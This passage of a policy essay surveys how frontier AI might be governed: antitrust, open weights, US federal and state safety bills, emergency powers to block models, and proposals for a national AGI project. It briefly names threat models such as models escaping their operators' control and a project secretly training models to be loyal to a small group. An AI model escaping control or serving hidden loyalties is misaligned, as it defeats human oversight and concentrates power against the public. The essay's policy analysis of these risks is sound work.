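One of Thierer's examples shows that officials can exert this pressure without owning shares in a company. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, threatened their licences over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about the president. The speech argument therefore counts against discretionary licensing as well as state ownership, and private ownership is only a limited safeguard. Sacks's fear that AI will "curate reality" applies equally to a private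 winner, which could shape opinion for its own purposes or at the request of a government that had only one company to persuade.

Some of the argument's supporters have applied it selectively. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), the civil-libertarian writer Mike Masnick complains that venture capitalists who attacked the Biden administration's largely voluntary AI guidelines have kept quiet about Trump's interest in company shares. The charge is fair, but Sacks did object in public, and the others' silence doesn't make the argument wrong.

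### What is left if one developer wins

People who want control of AI to be dispersed can turn to antitrust law, open weights and rules on access. All three work better at preventing a single winner than at dealing with one that has already emerged.

Antitrust is slow. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a member of the team that rewrote the Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook recalls that the case was already late. The agency lost at trial, but even if it had won, a remedy might not have arrived until 2029, 17 years after Facebook bought Instagram. American law also punishes companies for gaining or keeping a monopoly by unlawful means, so a developer that pulled ahead through its own research might have done nothing illegal. If it used its best systems only in-house, a court might not even find a market that it had monopolised.

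Antitrust can do more while rivals still exist, by stopping them from merging or becoming dependent on the same backers. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* urges action against deals in which large technology firms supply developers with cloud computing in return for shares. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, however, called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*).

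An AI company would in one respect be easier to break up than companies in other industries. A court can't give two successor companies the same oil refinery, but it could give each a full copy of the model weights and half the compute, so they would start level. It would be harder to get the order in time and to make the company obey it, when the state may depend on the company's systems for defence.

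Open weights work faster because anyone can run a model as soon as its developer publishes it. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by early August. The signatories argue that open models spread the gains from AI, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many more people look for flaws. They also argue that a few closed models create single points of failure, but admit that nobody can recall weights after release. Amodei accepts much of this and opposes a ban on open models, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

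Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes both the appeal and the limits of open weights. They could be the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs", because only a model that people can download is truly theirs. But people don't have the compute to improve such a model as a frontier developer would. Open models would thus preserve a good deal of personal independence under a single winner without challenging its lead. The winner would also have no reason to publish its own weights. A government could force it to, which would create rivals almost at once, but that would be a drastic seizure of private property and would give the same system to every hostile state and criminal group.

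Access rules would make a dominant developer serve competitors and customers on fair terms. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* shows why such rules might matter even without a single winner, because businesses paid over $37 billion in 2025 to build on foundation models and three companies dominate the supply. The rules might forbid what Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Evans (2026), it announced that Claude would be less effective at helping with frontier model development and that users would not be able to see when this was happening. Anthropic later reversed course. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

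A rule against such hidden limits would need inspectors who could compare the model a company sells with the one it uses itself. Without some such regulator, nobody could enforce equal access against a company determined to evade it, though Sacks dismisses the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices known for their queues. Keeping AI dispersed when one developer pulls ahead therefore requires a fairly strong state that acts while the developer still has rivals.

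## The case for private developers under binding public rules

Dispersal needs a strong state, but that state could regulate AI companies without owning shares in them. On this view, companies should build the models and release only those the law allows. Supporters want companies to keep competing to find better methods, but not to decide for themselves whether a dangerous model is safe enough. Officials who do not also operate the models they judge have no product of their own to defend, and the government does not gain command of the country's strongest AI systems.

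Two of the firms that such a law would bind have asked for one. In June, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. OpenAI published a blueprint the same month, in which it accepts that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

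*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a critique by a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, gives a practical reason to legislate soon. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, heavy regulation will fall to the federal government, because no state has the staff or the constitutional standing for it. An agency can't learn to do this in a few months, so it has to start before an emergency. Otherwise the executive will improvise, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model.

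### Where the bills and laws stand

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. The most developed began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced a successor that covers only catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January.

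In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, has been negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, but they have not published a text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes discussions of a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Newsquawk (2026) relays an account from the news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic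 put it on hold.

Anthropic has produced two different designs. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June as a set of options for lawmakers. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of the framework into legislative language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it.

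The states have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* in July.

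### Which developers the rules reach

The FRONTIER Act scales its duties to the developer's size, to meet the complaint that safety law favours large firms. It places developers in three tiers based on their size over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
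| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual compliance auditor; send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

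The June draft set its threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that Anthropic's framework would apply to Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

Khan objects that audits and evaluations still make it harder for a start-up to enter the frontier tier. The added expense is probably small. A firm that has just reached the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a verification bill of $50 million a year would add only about 1.5%. Delay could hurt the firm more, because a challenger has to release quickly to catch up.

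A more serious flaw in the thresholds is that a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to reach either upper tier of the FRONTIER Act. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would need no safety framework and no verifier, even though it is the kind of developer most likely to keep a powerful system to itself. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because that framework applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

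Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not adjust for the algorithmic progress that Barnett describes. Even at the slowest rate he gives, developers could match today's 10²⁶-operation model within a year using about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would fall outside the whole Act, including its emergency powers. Anthropic recommends a yearly review of the criteria and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

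### Who tests, and who pays the tester

Under California's law, developers describe their own precautions. Anthropic responded with a framework that covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, much of it drawn from practices it already followed. xAI meets the requirement with a minimal document written in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

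Illinois adds an outside auditor, but the developer chooses and pays that auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble. Only the possibility of a lawsuit after a disaster would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything. He blames this weakness on a state government's lack of capacity to run a technical inspection programme for companies based elsewhere, not on the law's drafting.

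The federal drafts try to prevent this by licensing the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe. But the Act also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This removes the one deterrent that Bullock found in the Illinois system, so the Act relies on officials to revoke licences. The Act also still lets the developer pick its verifier, whereas Anthropic's framework suggests that the industry pay into a common fund and that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

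The company's leaked bill kept little of this. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators would register with Commerce but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Under the bill, Commerce could never set standards for them.

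A government laboratory could do the testing instead. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, this might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. The government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no auditor can match, but it lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent. OpenAI would address these gaps by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, develop its methods with the companies.

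Capture can begin when a regulator learns its trade from the firms it regulates and comes to share their idea of what is reasonable, much as Alfred Kahn saw in the airline industry. It can start even before the law exists. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on the Senate text in September, before the public could read it. Khan's remedy is public notice, open comment and a stated reason for each rule change. The FRONTIER Act requires that process for its regulations.

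In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports asked for government, not companies, to set the safety standards. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets this demand. Commerce would write minimum requirements, but each verifier would propose its own benchmarks for approval. The Act's standard accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether they do.

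### Who can block a model

A finding of danger is useful only if somebody can act on it. Bullock's main complaint about the June draft's auditing section was that it did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found the safeguards inadequate. A developer might hire an auditor, open its records and still be free to ignore the advice. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. A very large developer must explain within 14 days how it has responded or will respond to each recommendation. The Act does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though Commerce could write rules that do.

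The FRONTIER Act, however, adds an emergency power that the draft lacked. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to come from the model providing help with weapons that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its operators' control.

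| Design | Who evaluates | Who can block | Grounds for blocking | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing at Commerce, then limited court review |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed verifier | Nobody | None | None needed |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator, perhaps licensed | An agency, directly or through a court | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Fast court review |
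| Anthropic's leaked bill | Self-certified evaluator | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale | The court decides afresh |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | None | None needed |

Under these designs, a developer can release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous, whereas a licensing system would keep the model off the market until the developer showed that it was safe. Senior officials in the Trump administration have considered licensing similar to drug approval, according to Bullock, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models. OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to requiring approval before release, because CAISI would test every frontier model first. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model before testing finished if the tests overran a deadline.

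### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose the law is fully in force and a very large developer plans to release a model in seven days. A test shows that the model would give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, beyond anything publicly available, and that users can easily get round its safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, much depends on who ran the test. If the licensed verifier ran it and concludes that the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, which leaves four days before the launch. The secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. A provisional order served on day 4 would take effect at once. It could stop the launch or merely restrict it, for example by allowing release only to vetted users or only with specified safeguards.

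The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days after that to decide. At the hearing, Commerce has to disclose the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 44. The provisional order expires on day 49 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on fresh findings. Except for constitutional claims, the company can challenge only a final order in court. The judge would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether it was the best one.

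If the company's own staff ran the test instead, a bad result would not be a "critical safety incident" under the Act. That term covers events such as stolen weights, actual harm or loss of control, so the company would not have to report the result to anyone within 72 hours. It would have to follow its own safety framework, which may forbid the launch, and publish its risk assessments by the day of release. The verifier could demand the results but would have to know to ask, so Commerce might first learn of the failure on launch day. Requiring companies to report failed tests in the listed risk areas would close this gap with little extra work.

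Anthropic's leaked bill also gives the evaluator 72 hours from the end of its assessment to report an imminent risk. The two designs differ in what happens next. Under Anthropic's, Commerce can't issue an order itself and has to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without deference to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the bill does not mention the harm of failing to block the model. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but if the court did not, the launch would go ahead. A court could later order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall published weights.

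Under the June draft, the company could launch on schedule. The verifier would record the weakness in a report that might come months later, and no official could veto the release, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*. The Senate's duty of care might work better, because a company that released a model days after it failed such a test would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable steps. But unless the secretary also used the power to block the release, the company would not have to prove this until afterward.

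Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken order could restrict a company's model for up to 45 days before any judge reviews the merits. That gives a politically appointed secretary a great deal of power, though the secretary must notify Congress within three days and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Act would also be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In a week-long emergency, it is better to restrict the model first and hear the legal challenge afterward, as the Act does. A reasonable amendment would let a judge hear the case within the first two weeks.

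### Washington against the states

Federal bills usually offer the industry relief from state law in return. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Critics quoted by ArcaMax complained that this made the federal rules a maximum instead of a minimum. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that because of this clause, enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

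He based his reasoning on how courts read such language. California once banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law may do. By the same logic, courts would strike down a state law about the use of AI if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock expected the draft to void a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many rules on children's chatbots. He was more concerned about laws that the states had yet to write. States have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a weak federal settlement could last for years while the risks grew.

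The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this. It overrides state rules on only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It explicitly exempts child protection, general laws and the states' own purchasing. That is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise. However, the Act drops the three-year limit and the June draft's section on whistleblowers. Bullock had already found that section too weak because it protected only employees who reported a breach of federal law, not those who reported a lawful but dangerous project.

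Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides state law before the federal system is working. The FRONTIER Act would create one. Its override has no separate start date, so it would apply on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules and approved a verifier the same day, the largest developers could wait until 18 months after enactment to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

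Anthropic's position on state AI laws has shifted. In June it opposed overriding them unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Its leaked bill would override the state frontier laws, stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and leave the Commerce Department unable to define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. Cimino has since said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough".

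### Binding a single winner

Rules on release do little to constrain a developer that keeps its best model in-house. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than most designs because the verifier's assessments and the secretary's orders also cover internal use. But unlike Anthropic's framework, the act does not list automated AI research as a catastrophic risk. The verifier can report more often but may let six months pass between reports, which is a long time at the doubled pace METR estimated.

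The Act's definition of catastrophe leaves a larger gap, because it requires a single incident with deaths, injuries or property damage. A company that lawfully built a decisive lead, and with it the power to defy the state, would cause no such incident in the process, so the secretary would have no grounds for an order. If concentration of power is the danger, the law has to cover it explicitly, for instance by making a very large lead in itself a reason for closer inspection.

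A single winner would also weaken the safeguards that do apply. A verifier with only one possible client could not afford to lose it. A common fund would become a fee paid by one company, and inspectors might need the winner's own AI to check its AI. The legal tests would also become harder to meet. Blocking one model does the public little harm while rivals sell similar ones. Once hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depend on one company, an order against it would do enormous harm, and the leaked bill would require the court to weigh that harm. The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits against risks would also make blocking harder to justify, because a model's benefits look greater the more people rely on it.

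Fines would not make up the difference. Violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act costs up to $10 million a day, or at most $3.65 billion for a year on a single count. That is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in its November share offering. Penalties scaled to global revenue, as Anthropic proposes, would hurt more, but a company that expected to dominate the economy might still pay them rather than comply.

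The Act's stronger powers apply to people and suppliers. Anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or directs others to, faces up to ten years in prison. The order also binds any outsider who knows of it and helps the developer evade it, which could include a cloud company that kept renting data centres to the developer. While a developer still relies on other firms' chips, power and buildings, a court can stop its work without its cooperation. A developer that owned all of these, or whose help the government needed to enforce its own orders, would be much harder to stop.

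## The case for a single national project

Supporters of a national project want the state to direct frontier AI development itself, usually by merging the leading laboratories into one secure programme and preventing anyone else from training comparable models. A government might prefer to do this before any developer becomes dominant if it doubts that its courts could stop one afterwards. Inspectors and judges can only review what a company has decided, whereas officials running a national project would make the decisions themselves and would not have to discover a dangerous model from outside and then win a court case about it.

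Some people in the industry are sympathetic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that nationalisation did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory", Futurism reports. But Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, regards nationalisation as a threat. Lichtenberg quotes him in June as saying he had been warning other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

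### A forecast from 2024

In "The Project," chapter IV of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration to come first, perhaps of a model helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems by itself. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start asking whether they needed a new Manhattan Project. The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

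He based the timing on Covid, which American officials played down until March 2020, when Congress suddenly approved spending worth more than a tenth of national output. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. Full-scale work did not begin until December 1941.

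So far the US government has talked about a Manhattan Project for AI more than it has acted to create one. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force has no statutory authority or budget, and its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

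Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project is still one to two years away. He correctly predicted that models would alarm officials, but so far private investors have financed the expansion he expected Congress to fund, and the laboratories remain rivals. His forecast is also hard to refute because he would count a relationship like the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin as a government project. A stricter test is who decides whether the next large training run goes ahead, and as of December 2026 the companies still do.

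### Nationalisation in the Senate

Two U.S. Senate texts raise the possibility of nationalisation, although both ask only for a study of it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

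The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can pursue broad objectives by itself for long periods, matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have all three characteristics.

A less conspicuous clause would give the government more, because it would require developers to hand over their code, training data and model weights whenever the energy secretary asked. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. An energy secretary who used this power fully would have a working copy of every American frontier model without buying shares in any developer, but would not have the chips or staff to improve the models.

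Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included a similar programme in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, objects in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that the draft directs the department to study nationalising AI laboratories. The summary in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the testing programme but omits nationalisation. Congress has passed neither text, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse in early January.

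### The security argument

Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a government project is the risk of theft. If superintelligence would decide a war, a hostile state will assign its best spies to steal the model weights, and he doubts that any private company could keep them out. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in sealed rooms and physical defence of the data centres. Only a government can provide much of this. A company's own safety precautions would be worthless once a less careful government had a copy of its model. He thinks this argument is enough by itself.

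He also argues that an intelligence explosion might require very fast decisions. Somebody might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, on the same day that intelligence reports suggested China had stolen the weights. A regulator that writes standards over several years can't decide that quickly. A company could, but it wouldn't have the secret intelligence, and its competitors might not wait. A single project could use part of its lead for safety work without first persuading its rivals to do the same.

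The government's own record on security is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence entered the department's business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear components in American nuclear weapons. A national project would presumably keep its weights on classified systems, which are harder to reach than business networks. But the breaches give reason to doubt that government control alone would make the weights safer.

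### The democratic argument

The other argument for state command is about who is entitled to hold such power, and it would apply even without foreign spies. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon, it is radical to leave it with a chief executive, who might be able to overthrow the government without the help of the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He disputes Zuckerberg's hope for a balance among many owners, pointing out that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than rival arsenals held by companies, restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons.

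Gibbons suggests that the nuclear chain of command may be a poor model because the American president alone can order a launch. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority. A project that copied the arrangement would replace one unaccountable decision-maker with another, although the president does have to face elections.

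On the left, the democratic argument is also about property and work. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI, because developers trained it on humanity's collective work, and that any public bailout should bring public ownership. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and argues that the people must win that control from a handful of owners. He thinks those owners are either building something that could kill everyone or committing fraud, and that outsiders can't tell which.

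In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a more detailed design in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Their plan would turn the research side of both companies into national laboratories under Congress and run their computing as a local or regional utility, like water. The models would be open, carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data. Schneier and Sanders would also drop the goal of artificial general intelligence, which they consider fanciful and antisocial.

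Supporters of public command want very different projects. Aschenbrenner wants a secret race to superintelligence, while Schneier and Sanders want a project that publishes its work and never tries to build superintelligence. One organisation could hardly do both. The secrecy that protects model weights from spies also hides the project from voters. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem, noting that neither Congress as a whole nor the vice-president knew about the original Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

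Ackerman faces a similar difficulty. He objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, yet his earlier *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, in Forever Wars, proposed that the military take operational control of their data centres. The democratic argument supports public command of AI only to the extent that the public can control whoever is in command.

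### How a government could assemble it

Merging the laboratories would give the project their researchers, model weights and methods, but few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner's version of the project therefore includes the cloud companies, in a joint venture with the laboratories and the government.

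Keeping everyone else from training a frontier model is harder than running the project. Epoch AI found in May that the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so a government that took over their share would leave more than enough for a rival. Even if it took every chip the five companies own, 29% of the world's total would remain outside its control. If a frontier run takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as Barnett estimates, a rival would need only a small part of that 29%. An exclusive project would therefore need either a legal limit on other people's training runs, enforced by inspectors, or control over the sale of new chips.

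A national project could use a contractor model, in which the government owns the sensitive assets and sets the task while a company supplies the staff and management. In nuclear weapons work, private firms make components but may never possess a finished weapon. In AI, a company could write the training software while the finished weights stayed in a government data centre. Aschenbrenner also expects contractors to develop civilian products later, as Boeing used its experience of building long-range bombers to make the 707 airliner.

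Compensation could cost far more than the project itself, since Anthropic alone is worth over a trillion dollars. Ackerman would pay the owners nothing and rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He learned only after publishing his column that France had paid huge sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. It is doubtful that American law would permit a seizure without compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that even Sanders's plan to take half the companies' stock would violate the Constitution's protection of private property.

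Schneier and Sanders avoid most of the expense by waiting for the companies to fail. Such failures seemed more likely in August than after Anthropic's record share offering in November. Their plan is also a poor response to a single winner, because the company pulling ahead is the least likely to go bankrupt.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, is the most systematic comparison of a merged project with several separate ones. It weighs three factors and concludes that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do harm.

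The first argument for a single project is that merging Western developers would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the gain may be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies, and because rivals also have reasons to expose one another's faults and publish safety research.

A single project could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling Western compute might lengthen it, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American one. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be hard to stop at the crucial moment.

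Forethought also finds that a single project could either help or harm information security. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defense. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and a very large project would have more people and buildings through which spies could get in. Forethought expects a merger to protect the model weights more from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to try. It also sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, which is the main weakness in Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone requires a government project.

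The decisive objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no Western rival, few outsiders would have the expertise to detect wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training the models to be loyal to a small group. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be weaker in comparison. It would also work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, since they would have to share the attention of one president. Lawmakers could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But the project could stop selling if the rules changed because, unlike a company in a competitive market, it would not need to sell good products to survive.

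Whether AI projects should be merged into one depends partly on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a fifth, which is a generous assumption. The risk would fall by two percentage points for someone who starts from 10%, and by ten for someone who starts from 50%. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as such a catastrophe, the first person should reject a merger that raises the risk of dictatorship by more than two points, while the second could accept an increase of up to ten.

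Forethought says it could also be wrong if China lacks the compute to speed up in response, or if several companies prove impossible to secure or regulate. The first possibility is more plausible now that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022.

Forethought's comparison also assumes that having several projects is a real alternative. It acknowledges that a merger would add less concentration if one developer were about to win anyway, but it does not think that outcome inevitable. If revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, the market can support at least two developers. The government could also limit a leader's advantage by forcing it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If such measures failed, the choice would be between a private winner and a public one,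 and a public winner would give the state control of the most capable AI as well as the army, the police and the tax office.

Two of Forethought's suggestions fall between a merger and open competition. In the first, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. In the second, the companies would stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either would give the state control over the most dangerous step and leave most of the commercial work to private firms.

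### Three American precedents

The United States has taken command of important technologies before, with very different results.

| Technology | Period of state control | What the state took | Cost | How control ended or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Full monopoly from 1946 to 1954 | Ownership of nuclear material and the plants that made it | About $2 billion for the Manhattan Project | Congress let licensed companies own reactors |
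| Railways | December 1917 to March 1920 | Command; the owners kept their shares | A loss of more than $1 billion | Congress returned them |
| Telephones and telegraphs | August 1918 to July 1919 | Command; the owners kept their shares | A loss of about $13 million | Congress returned them |

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a state can lead a new technology. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, and it produced a working bomb in July 1945, less than four years after full-scale work began. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act barred private patents on nuclear weapons and made nearly all knowledge about them secret from the moment of its discovery. Contractors still did much of the work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and General Electric ran the plutonium plant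 at Hanford.

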